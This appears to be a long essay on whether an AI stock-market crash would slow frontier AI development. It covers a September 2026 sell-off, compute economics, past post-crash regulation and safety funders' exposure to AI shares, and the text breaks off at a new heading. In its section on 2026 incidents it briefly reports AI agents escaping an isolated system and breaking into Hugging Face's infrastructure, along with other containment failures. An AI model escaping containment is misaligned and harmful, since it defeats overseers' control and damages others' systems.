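In September, people much more influential than campaigners tried warning the public. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to AI safety. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, citing a risk that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him over the weekend, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026).

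The selling began in Asia on Monday and spread through Europe to New York. Chip and AI-hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion of market value, according to a preliminary count in 樊's Yicai article *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (2026). 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) reports that every share in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell. Outside AI, it was a fairly ordinary day, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

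Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, three of the companies that spend the most on AI, were even up that morning, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose more than any other sector by the close, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on 14 September | Source |
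|---|---|---|
| Teradyne (chip-testing equipment) | −13.3% | 金融界 |
| SoftBank (a major investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% | Choe |
| Siemens Energy (turbines for data centres) | more than −8% | 樊 |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | −6% | 樊 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | 金融界 |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Choe |
| Kospi (South Korean shares) | −3.3% | Choe |
| Amazon | −1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | Xinhua |
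| S&P 500 | −0.48% | Xinhua |
| Meta | +1.4% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | almost +2% (morning) | Roytburg |
| S&P 500 communication services | +2.79% | Xinhua |

Investors had other bad news that day. Brent crude, the main international oil price, passed $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68, after Saudi Arabia shut a strategic pipeline during a widening conflict in the Middle East. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5%, and the thirty-year rate climbed to 5.38%. The previous Friday's inflation report had come in high, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. That delayed a large gain for SoftBank, so some of its fall had little to do with safety.

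But expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt most companies, and they don't explain why Microsoft rose while Intel and AMD fell by 5% or more. Part of the gap between chipmakers and other companies may still come from interest rates, which tend to hit shares harder when their prices depend on profits far in the future. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Bank, said that oil and bond yields had already left investors with little tolerance for bad news. The slowdown call probably caused most of the gap, but nobody can say exactly how much.

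The September fall was also smaller than several that had nothing to do with safety. The same chip index had dropped 10.3% on the Friday in June when Broadcom disappointed investors. In early July it lost 12% in two sessions as investors moved their money into software, according to Constantin's *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026). Trouble at Intel took $1 trillion off chipmakers' value in one day, about twice the September loss (Tom's Hardware, *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*).

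### Why Amodei's warning was different from bubble talk

Amodei and Altman decide how much computing power two of the world's largest AI developers buy. When they say they want to slow down, even Nvidia investors who think the danger is nonsense learn something about Nvidia's future orders. A campaigner who says the same thing doesn't give investors this information, because campaigners don't control any orders. So the sell-off shows that investors react to AI companies' leaders, but it is very weak evidence of how they would react to anyone else.

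Investors also had to guess what slowing down would involve. 金融界 lists three possibilities: companies could release models less often, stop making training runs bigger, or cut spending on data centres. Releasing models less often would merely delay some sales, but cutting data-centre spending would hit the whole hardware supply chain.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg why the hyperscalers could gain from a slowdown. They have to keep building data centres to meet demand if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress stops, they can "just digest what they have", collecting revenue from the data centres they already own while spending much less on new ones. Amazon's cash flow surged in a similar way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

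The sums are large enough to matter to shareholders. If the hyperscalers had spent a tenth less over the past year and earned the same, their combined free cash flow would have roughly doubled. So these companies could cut spending because their shareholders would rather have the cash, even if capital doesn't become more expensive.

Bubble talk might not affect hyperscalers the way Amodei's warning did. His warning implied that AI works alarmingly well, so customers would presumably keep paying for existing data centres. If AI is a bubble, those data centres may never earn back what they cost. Hyperscalers would still save money by building less, but their shareholders would also have to expect lower revenue, and their shares could easily fall along with Nvidia's.

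Some people doubted that spending would fall. The analyst Dan Ives pointed out that other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Chinese companies weren't slowing down. Z.AI, one of China's leading developers, had just raised another $5 billion. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American housing before 2008, called warnings like Amodei's a way for big AI companies to hold down smaller ones, according to 樊. If Burry distrusts Amodei's motives, safety advocates such as PauseAI are unlikely to influence his investment decisions.

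The warnings also divided politicians, giving the industry's critics an argument and its supporters someone to blame. Senators were discussing a law that would make AI companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions, 樊 reports. President Trump told an AI conference that the fears were "a hoax", according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

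Development didn't slow much in the following weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR had unusually good access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A month is also too short for a fall in share prices to affect research, and the sell-off didn't prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November.

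Anthropic has since postponed at least one training run to January 2027, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. It did so voluntarily and had plenty of money at the time.

### What companies would do if money became scarce

If a crash, whatever its cause, made it much harder for AI companies to raise capital, they would still have to pay for a lot of computing power they have already ordered, much of it under contracts they can't cancel. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, takes about two years to build. The owners of a site that opens in 2028 may well have raised most of the money for it already.

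Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in a discussion below an essay on a possible crash that he thought much of the growth in computing power was already "baked in". If companies cut their spending now, he thought, the effect might not appear for a couple of years. By then, further advances could have brought the investors back.

Todd also argued that shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenue doesn't depend heavily on the economy. People keep searching and companies keep renting servers in a recession. But he conceded that this seemed more plausible when he first wrote the essay. Since then, companies have paid for more of their computing power with debt, and the hyperscalers' spending has grown much larger relative to their revenue.

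Long contracts don't guarantee that the spending will happen either, because a bankrupt customer can't pay even if its contract is "non-cancellable". The contracts would keep construction going in a mild downturn, but in a severe one they would help to spread financial trouble, because a data-centre owner whose largest tenant stops paying may be unable to repay its own lenders.

Some developers can increasingly cover their costs with revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading developers has grown at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026, up from 4.7 times in 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter. That was about 60% of its revenue. Without new investors, the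 company could probably keep most of its chips running despite its many other costs, but it couldn't keep quadrupling its spending every year for long.

OpenAI, which still loses billions every quarter, would have to cut back much sooner. But if customers and researchers moved from the struggling companies to the healthy ones, frontier development as a whole would slow less than OpenAI did.

A crash would also make computing power cheaper for the developers that survived it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. Thousands of other businesses owned or used the rest, and many of them would give up their chips in a crash. If a developer had to cut its budget for rented chips by 30% while rents fell by half, it could rent 40% more chips than before (0.7 / 0.5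 = 1.4). A crash could therefore speed up the richest developers for a year or two. The low rents wouldn't last longer because chips go out of date within a few years and companies would be slow to build new data centres.

### Whether spending less would slow progress

The argument that a crash would slow AI a great deal is based on the growth of spending rather than its level. A reader who replied to Todd argued that AI improves because computing power and algorithms improve exponentially, which they do because investment and the number of people in the field grow exponentially. A crash would end the growth in investment and probably the growth in staff as well. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple had more than $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it, so a stock-market crash would hardly have held back its phones.

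According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, and scale is the main cause of AI's progress. If developers could afford only as much computing power as they used last year, they would miss out on a very large improvement, even if their budgets hadn't fallen.

Todd's point about data centres already under construction weakens one part of the argument that a crash would slow AI development. That part predicts a vicious circle in which less investment produces weaker models, weaker models earn less, and investors withdraw even more. If data centres that companies paid for before the crash keep models improving for two years after it, the circle may never start.

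Anthropic gave a stronger reason for doubt on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is lower than outsiders had generally guessed. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

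Kaplan's data include examples of models that improved without better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that were almost equally good at predicting text. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. The later versions gained from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

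If algorithms matter that much, an AI developer short of money could still make progress. But "most" of the Claude models may not include the biggest ones, as Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, which Kaplan still considers "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Researchers think of changes to a model and then test them by training many smaller models, which uses a lot of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

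software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Here "labour" includes work that AI does. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli puts that share below 50%, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a crash could slow progress. If a developer kept all its researchers but had half the computing power for experiments that it would otherwise have had, it would progress at 0.5^0.45 ≈ 73% of its normal speed and be about three months behind after a year. If it also lost half its research labour, it would progress at half speed and be six months behind after a year. Both losses may well happen together, since AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments.

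A halt in the growth of computing power can slow AI progress as much as a cut. Suppose a developer expected its research computing power to quadruple in a year, roughly in line with Anthropic's spending, but it stays flat. By the end of the year, the developer has a quarter of the computing power it planned for and is progressing at about 54% of the planned speed. This estimate comes from a simple formula that nobody has tested on a crash.

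A lack of computing power could also make good algorithms less useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Switching to the transformer gave about the same benefit as using six times more computing power in a tiny training run, and 28 times more in a run a hundred times larger. On this evidence, someone who invents a better algorithm but can't afford a bigger training run gets only part of the benefit.

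How much this matters is unclear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithms work better at larger scale, but guesses that this would only slightly slow AI that improves itself through better software. He reasons that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so their figures include only a little of the benefit of growing scale. He also asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

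A delay at the leading American companies isn't necessarily a delay for the world. If Chinese developers are six months behind and continue at their usual speed while American progress stops for a year, the frontier is delayed by only six months, because the Chinese developers catch up and then take the lead. They might not keep their speed, since they learn a lot from American models and a crash in New York could frighten investors in Hong Kong too. But they have their own investors, as Z.AI showed in September.

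Smaller developers would also keep catching up. The computing power needed to match a given level of ability may fall by a factor of 16 to 60 every year, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit. An earlier study of the years up to 2023 found a factor of about 3. At the newer rates, if a model costs $100 million in computing power to train today, matching it a year from now would cost about $2–6 million. Catching up might also slow if the leading developers stopped publishing and releasing new ideas to copy. Still, a crash that delayed the most capable model by a year would do much less to keep other people from getting today's dangerous abilities.

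### Whether anyone would use the extra time

A year's delay helps only if people use it, and in a planned slowdown they could agree beforehand on how. Amodei's September essay asked companies to make good use of the time they gained, for example by bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Developers would pause at each limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, as Kaplan describes.

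A crash would end when investors came back, whether or not anyone had made AI safer. Until then, safety researchers would compete for chips and salaries inside companies desperate for revenue. Safety research costs money, so Huang's claim that investment makes AI safer is partly true, though it is also convenient for Nvidia. But governments and outside researchers would have longer to prepare for each new model, and not all of their budgets depend on AI shares. Some of this time would probably be used well, though less of it than in a planned slowdown of the same length.

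### An expected delay of nine hours

Suppose that a campaign to spread the bubble narrative raises the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points, and that a crash delays frontier AI by 12 months. Both numbers are purely illustrative. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected delay is

0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 hours,

or about nine hours. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the campaign makes no difference, and in the remaining one it gains a year.

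Both inputs may be generous. A developer that kept all its staff but had half its usual computing power for research would take nearly four years to fall 12 months behind, under the formula Tadepalli uses. If AI is a bubble, it will probably burst eventually without the campaigners' help, so they would mostly be changing the date. The calculation also assumes that a crash can only slow AI down, although cheap chips might briefly speed up the richest developers.

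The expected delay grows in proportion to the inputs, so a campaign ten times as influential would gain three and a half days. For comparison, OpenAI paused training its frontier models for two weeks in August because its safety systems couldn't keep up, as 樊's outlet reported at the time. To gain an expected two weeks, the campaigners would have to raise the chance of a crash by almost four percentage points. It is hard to imagine a few nonprofits doing that in a market that Sharma and Dalio haven't managed to talk down.

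Nine hours of delay could still be worth having for someone who thinks each month noticeably lowers the risk of a catastrophe. But the same 0.1 percentage points apply to the savings and jobs that households would lose in a crash. A tiny chance of success shrinks the expected harm as well as the expected benefit, so it can't make a harmful crash worth encouraging. Campaigners, however, put their reputation at risk as soon as they start talking, whether or not a crash comes.

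## Whether a crash would help or hurt the case for AI safety

A crash could easily come without campaigners' help, and they would have to deal with its political effects either way. People who worry about AI disagree about these effects. Some expect a crash to weaken the industry's influence over politicians and make strict rules possible. Others expect politicians to conclude that AI was never worth worrying about.

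### Ellen's window of opportunity

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, thinks a crash could help. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen expects that executives short of money would struggle to fight coordinated campaigns against them, journalists would turn on companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about the wasted money as well as the harm. Ellen thinks the companies' opponents could then briefly win rules that are out of reach in a boom.

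Ellen preferred this opening to a "warning shot", meaning an accident that shows people how dangerous AI is before it does something much worse. Nobody knows when a warning shot will come, and an AI that could cause a convincing one would already be hard to restrain. The industry might also keep its political backing by promising safer versions. As an example, Ellen cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It has continued even though some people suspect it caused a catastrophe.

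But Ellen didn't think safety advocates were ready to use a crash. Many had spent years advising companies and governments on the assumption that AI would soon be very powerful, and after a crash people would "dismiss and ridicule" them for saying so. Ellen therefore wanted to fund a movement outside AI safety, with some members willing to break the law peacefully. It could draw on artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, families targeted by deepfakes and some Christians, all of whom were already angry about AI. These groups might agree on limits to data scraping, protections for workers and stricter liability for AI products. Whatever their supporters' motives, these rules could make general-purpose AI harder to develop and sell.

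In the most popular comment on Ellen's post, Seth Herd asked how anyone was supposed to take advantage of a crash, which the post didn't explain. Ellen replied that experienced organisers were still working on a plan.

Another commenter, Knight Lee, doubted that a crash would change how people saw AI. Lee argued that larger companies would buy the ones that failed, the failures probably wouldn't all come at once, and people would keep using whichever AI was most popular. Lee expected outrage only from investors, who are used to losing bets. Ellen answered that the industry depends so heavily on promises that the failure of one leading company would scare investors away from the others. Lee partly accepted this and put the chance of such a chain of failures at 25%.

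Mitchell Porter pointed out that Google has "oceans of money" and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich patrons. Vladimir Nesov added that developers can quickly cut their spending on training, while cloud companies are stuck with data centres that take years to pay off, so cloud companies would take most of the damage. Ellen called this "a solid point" and worried that a crash would give researchers cheap computing. She conceded that a crash "is by itself not enough to deter these companies" and that an organised movement would also be needed.

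These objections especially weaken the claim about lobbying. Lobbyists cost almost nothing compared with data centres, so a hyperscaler that halved its capital expenditure could still afford as many lobbyists as it wanted. A crash would hurt the industry's lobbying mainly by making politicians reluctant to be seen helping the industry. That depends on how much the public blames the companies, and Ellen assumes it will blame them a lot.

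### Leicht's fear that safety policy would lose its premise

Leicht expects a crash to seriously harm safety policy. He argues that frontier AI experts earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Nearly everything they ask for depends on the premise that AI is a bigger deal than politicians think. A crash would look like evidence against that premise, even if the technology kept improving.

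He gives a good reason why it might keep improving. Investors have put money into futures that can't all happen. Some have backed Gulf states that hope to run AI for the whole world, and others have backed countries that want their own data centres. If either plan succeeds, many of the investments in the other will fail. A few such failures could start a wider sell-off, and politicians would stop boasting about data centres, which would worry investors even more.

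Politicians also remember what advocates tell them. An advocate who had spent two years showing officials the most alarming test results and the largest investment figures would have trouble explaining after a crash that these were never predictions about share prices. Leicht thinks safety policy is especially vulnerable because neither party naturally supports it. The right dislikes regulation, and the left distrusts talk of rapid progress because it associates such talk with Silicon Valley.

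A harsher forecast on LessWrong is that after a crash, people would see talk of AGI and its dangers as puffery, since companies such as OpenAI had used the danger to make their product sound valuable. Anyone who had repeated the warnings would look like a fraud or a dupe. The forecaster also saw a benefit, which is that a bubble would suggest there is more time to prepare for AGI.

Ellen, Leicht and the LessWrong forecaster all expect the public to ridicule warnings about very powerful AI, so it is a little surprising that Ellen still looks forward to the aftermath of a crash. Leicht agrees with Ellen that the industry would suffer politically. Environmentalists, trade unions and copyright campaigners who had lost fights with it would say the crash proved them right. He expects populists on the left and right to gain, and to use the crash as an excuse to ignore the specialists.

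So their real disagreement is over whether rules written by angry people who don't believe in catastrophic risk would still reduce that risk. Some would, such as a ban on new data centres, which slows a developer whether the ban's supporters fear superintelligence or high electricity bills. But a law that protects call-centre jobs does nothing about a model that can help design a virus, and neither law would help anyone find out what a company's most capable model is doing inside the company before its release. Ellen's strategy could produce blunt limits on building AI, but it is much less likely to produce outside testing, which requires lawmakers to believe there is a danger to test for.

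Leicht allows that a small crash could be useful. Politicians tend to judge AI by its latest products, which don't show some of the largest risks, such as those from models that companies use only internally. A market correction might help break that habit if serious people still had their credibility. Ellen and Leicht both wrote in 2025, and neither offered much evidence about earlier crashes.

### What earlier crashes led to

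Crashes tend to produce new laws. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, the legal historian Stuart Banner looked at three centuries of English and American rules on trading shares and government debt, and found that most major ones came right after crashes. Securities prices in England fell in six periods between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them. Banner explains that people have always suspected speculators of cheating, but while prices are rising, many people are making money and oppose restrictions. Much of that opposition disappears when prices fall.

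The same could happen with AI. Millions of people own AI shares through their pensions, and they would have less reason to protect the industry if their gains disappeared. But Banner studied only rules about financial trading, so his evidence can't show whether crashes also lead to other kinds of rules.

The dot-com crash is a better test because the companies that failed were selling a new technology. The main law that followed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, dealt with accounting and company boards. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002, after Enron, an energy trader, had gone bankrupt following the publication of fraudulent accounts. The Senate acted only that summer, when a similar scandal broke at the telecoms company WorldCom and elections were a few months away (Romano 2005, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*).

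Much of Romano's account supports Ellen. The collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, weakened the business groups and accountants who would normally have fought the law. In June 2002 only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, down from an average of 29% over the previous five years.

But the Nasdaq had peaked in March 2000, more than two years before the law passed. Investors had already lost enormous sums by the time Enron failed, and it took fraud to make Congress act. If AI companies crash because they built too many data centres, without any fraud, voters may be much less angry than Ellen expects.

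Romano also found that many of the new rules were old proposals. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting as early as the 1970s. The Enron scandal also helped pass a stalled campaign finance law, although the company's political donations had nothing to do with its bankruptcy. So a scandal can help pass a law about something else if the bill is already written and voters associate its subject with the wrongdoers. But Romano argues that Congress ignored research suggesting that several of the accounting law's main provisions would do little for investors. An AI law written in a similar hurry could also be bad.

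The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was mostly about banks and consumer finance. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali, who studies technology policy at Vanderbilt University, says the Act created a consumer protection bureau partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one before the crisis. He says bolder ideas, such as banking at post offices, mostly arrived about five years later, when Congress had moved on.

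The Act also covered dangers that had nothing to do with banks. According to the SEC's *Specialized Corporate Disclosure*, companies had to report whether their products needed certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and mine operators had to report safety violations. The Congressional Research Service (2014) explains that Congress was worried about armed conflict in the Congo. An explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, three months before the Act passed.

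These provisions are only somewhat encouraging for safety advocates, because they require companies to publish information without prohibiting anything. The mining rule also responded to a separate disaster, so the financial crisis provided a convenient bill more than a reason to act.

Judging by this record, a crash mostly leads to rules about whatever people think caused it, which for AI would be the financing. Congress could pass a useful law on off-balance-sheet debt that doesn't mention runaway AI.

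### An agenda that is already written

One such programme is Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026), which offers Congress eight groups of proposals so that it won't have to improvise. They would restrict circular deals and hidden debt, prosecute fraud, protect workers, and ban business models that depend on tracking people. None is about catastrophic risk, partly because Ramzanali chose to cover the economic crisis and leave aside other crises that AI might cause, such as a national security incident.

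Some of the proposals would still matter to safety advocates. Ramzanali wants to stop companies that develop AI models from owning data centres or designing chips. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, and Nvidia its stakes in AI developers. He argues that independent cloud companies would have less reason to subsidise AI development, so developers would have to persuade more outside investors to fund them. He also suggests requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, which could make it harder for criminals to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

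Another proposal could work against a slowdown. Ramzanali wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and to keep funding AI research that companies drop. Academics could use the cloud to study safety, but also to make AI more capable.

The new digital regulator he proposes would deal with privacy, competition and transparency. Safety advocates might persuade Congress to add dangerous capabilities to that list, much as other campaigners got mine safety provisions into a banking law. Without such an effort, the agency would probably have no staff who could tell whether a model is dangerous.

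Ramzanali also describes how a crash could make AI companies behave worse. He cites the historian Matthew Crain, who found that the dot-com bubble sped up the growth of advertising based on tracking people. If AI companies suddenly need profits, Ramzanali expects them to turn to such advertising too. They might also spend less time testing their models.

### Why the rules might not last

Even a good law passed after a crisis can weaken over time. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Financial companies usually get their way because they are rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and badly organised. A crisis briefly allows an ambitious politician to organise the investors and pass a law. Once the crisis is over, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, and Congress later weakens it.

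By 2018 this had largely happened. Coffee (2018) wrote that American financial policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. He thought the tests of whether banks could survive a crisis might have been the most useful part of the Dodd-Frank Act, and Congress had already cut those tests back.

Banks kept a lot of influence even when they were least popular. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* notes that Democrats had large majorities after the financial crisis and that the public broadly supported reining in Wall Street. But the financial sector was still by far the largest source of campaign contributions. That fits the objection to Ellen's claim about lobbying, because the hyperscalers would resemble the surviving banks more than Enron. They would be unpopular for a while but would still exist when the public lost interest.

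Coffee's explanation of why financial reforms fail also applies to AI. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system, and he calls its prevention "a political orphan". Everyone benefits a little from preventing it, but even pension funds and unions may side with the banks, because stricter rules can reduce lending and employment. After an AI crash, unions whose members build data centres and pension funds that still own AI shares could easily want the industry to recover before anyone restricts it. Safety advocates would have to defend a new law for years against opponents with far more money.

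### When people stop believing in AI

The financial crises of 2002 and 2008 show what happens when people get angry with an industry. Leicht also fears that people will stop taking AI seriously. The best-known precedent for that comes from Britain, where the head of the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. According to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the council wanted help deciding which projects to support.

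Lighthill's 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave what he called a lay person's view of the field, formed over two months of reading and talking to researchers. Many people blame its criticisms for the sharp slowdown in AI research that followed, later called an "AI winter". *What is science for?*, by Agar, traces those criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research solves practical problems. It also shows that the Science Research Council steered the supposedly independent report from the start.

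No market crashed in this case. A public funder lost confidence and researchers lost funding, but no rules on AI followed. There was hardly any AI in use to regulate, so the episode is weak evidence about whether lawmakers would ignore AI's dangers today. Still, it is a reminder that officials who think AI doesn't work can give it less attention, which is easier than regulating it.

A crash that caused a recession could also make people worry less about distant dangers. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, tested this for climate change. When unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they also became less likely to think global warming was happening or to support policies against it. When a California county's unemployment rose, fewer of its residents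 chose the environment as the most important policy issue.

According to *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the pattern goes back to the 1970s and covers several recessions and recoveries. People who feel economically at risk adjust their other opinions to fit, and find reasons to think the environment can wait. The state of the national economy affects these opinions more than whether a person has lost their job.

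A recession changed people's beliefs about whether the planet is warming, as well as their priorities, even though unemployment has no bearing on warming. Safety advocates should expect at least as strong a reaction after an AI crash, because many people would take the crash as direct evidence about AI.

AI differs from climate change in that Americans would certainly blame AI companies for a recession that began with AI, whereas few blamed oil companies for the recession after 2008. The public could then become angrier with the industry but less afraid of AI itself, which is close to what Leicht predicts. The size of this effect would depend on how far the crash spread. If it stayed mostly within the technology industry, unemployment might barely rise in most of the country.

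### Whether the incidents of 2026 have changed this

When Ellen and Leicht wrote, the case for safety policy rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. There have been several warning shots since. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated computer system and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. LawAI then co-hosted an event on the failures, where Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, gave the keynote.

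This weakens Leicht's argument. Even if a crash makes forecasts look foolish, the break-in still happened, and a politician doesn't have to believe in AGI to want companies to keep their agents under control. The law on reasonable precautions that senators were discussing in September doesn't depend on a forecast either.

AI shares fell heavily in November, partly because investors feared tougher rules. This is limited evidence that demand for regulation doesn't simply fall with share prices. But that fall wasn't a crash, and nobody yet knows what Congress would do if OpenAI ran out of money.

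Some demands would survive a crash better than others. Advocates can defend outside testing and the secure handling of agents by pointing to things that have already happened. The treaty PauseAI wants would be harder to defend, because the case for it rests on much more capable systems that don't exist yet. A politician who has just watched the industry shrink may see no need for a treaty to stop it growing. Opponents of any kind of rule could also argue that the government shouldn't burden companies that are struggling to survive. President Trump, who already calls the fears "a hoax", would probably cite the crash as proof.

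The effect would also depend on what caused the crash. If customers abandoned AI because agents kept breaking into systems, the crash would be strong evidence that AI is dangerous, and safety advocates would seem to have predicted it. If the cause was disappointing revenue, like OpenAI's in early December, most people would conclude that AI had been overrated. A crash over revenue looks more likely at the moment, since investors are mostly worried about revenue and debt.

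So safety advocates have little political reason to welcome a crash. It would probably make lawmakers more willing to act against AI companies, but mainly on finance and jobs. Another serious incident would do more than a fall in share prices to bring about rules on catastrophic risk, though nobody should welcome that either.

### Safety groups would lose money too

Many of the people who pay for AI safety work got rich from technology, and some still own shares in AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long been the field's main funder and still seemed to own some Meta shares in 2024. Other donors have stakes in Anthropic. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that will presumably go to safety.

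At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, a 1% stake in the company was worth $17.6 billion, far more than donors now give to AI safety in a year. A 70% fall in the share price would wipe out $12.3 billion of that. Employees of newly listed companies usually can't sell their shares for several months, so a crash this winter would probably come before many of them had sold.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger and the value of the shares both grow, so the donor has more money when it is most needed. If AI stalls, the donor has less money, but the problem is less urgent.

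Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. In a crash, its AI shares fall by 70% and its other investments by 30%. In a boom, its AI shares triple and its other investments rise by 20%. These figures are illustrative.

| Share of wealth in AI companies | Yearly grants now | After a crash | After a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $350 million | $600 million |
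| One-fifth | $500 million | $310 million | $780 million |
| Half | $500 million | $250 million | $1,050 million |

Selling every AI share would reduce losses from a crash but not prevent them, because other investments would fall too. Avoiding AI shares is also difficult, because even an ordinary index fund is partly an investment in AI. Ramzanali notes that seven technology companies, all of which rely on the AI boom, make up 35% of the American stock market.

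Mission hedging has a political drawback. Critics compare it to climate campaigners investing in oil companies, and a donor with billions in Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer rules that Anthropic would accept. The hedge also assumes that safety work is less urgent when share prices are low. That is true if prices fall because AI has stopped improving, but not if investors lose faith while the models keep getting better, which is the kind of crash Leicht expects.

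Mission hedging also fails if Ellen is right that a crash would briefly make strict rules possible. That would be the best time to pay for organisers, lawyers and draft bills, but donors would have just lost much of their money. One proposed answer is to do the opposite and hold investments that rise when AI shares fall. Few donors would like this, since they would lose money every year the boom continued and would profit from a crash that made many other people poorer.

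Safety groups have lost a major funder in a crash before. In 2022 the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised more than $100 million in grants, many of them for work on AI risk. FTX collapsed that November. Some groups never received money they had planned around, and others later had to return what they had received. The source of the money also hurt the groups' reputations. A fall in AI shares needn't involve fraud, as FTX's collapse did, but journalists would still ask why people who warned about AI companies had been funded by shares in them.

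## Who would pay for a crash, and what advocates would be responsible for

A foundation that loses a third of its money in a crash can still pay its staff. Many other people would lose money they were counting on, and most of them never decided to invest in AI. A crash would affect them through their pensions, jobs, loan rates or electricity bills.

### Savers who never bought an AI share

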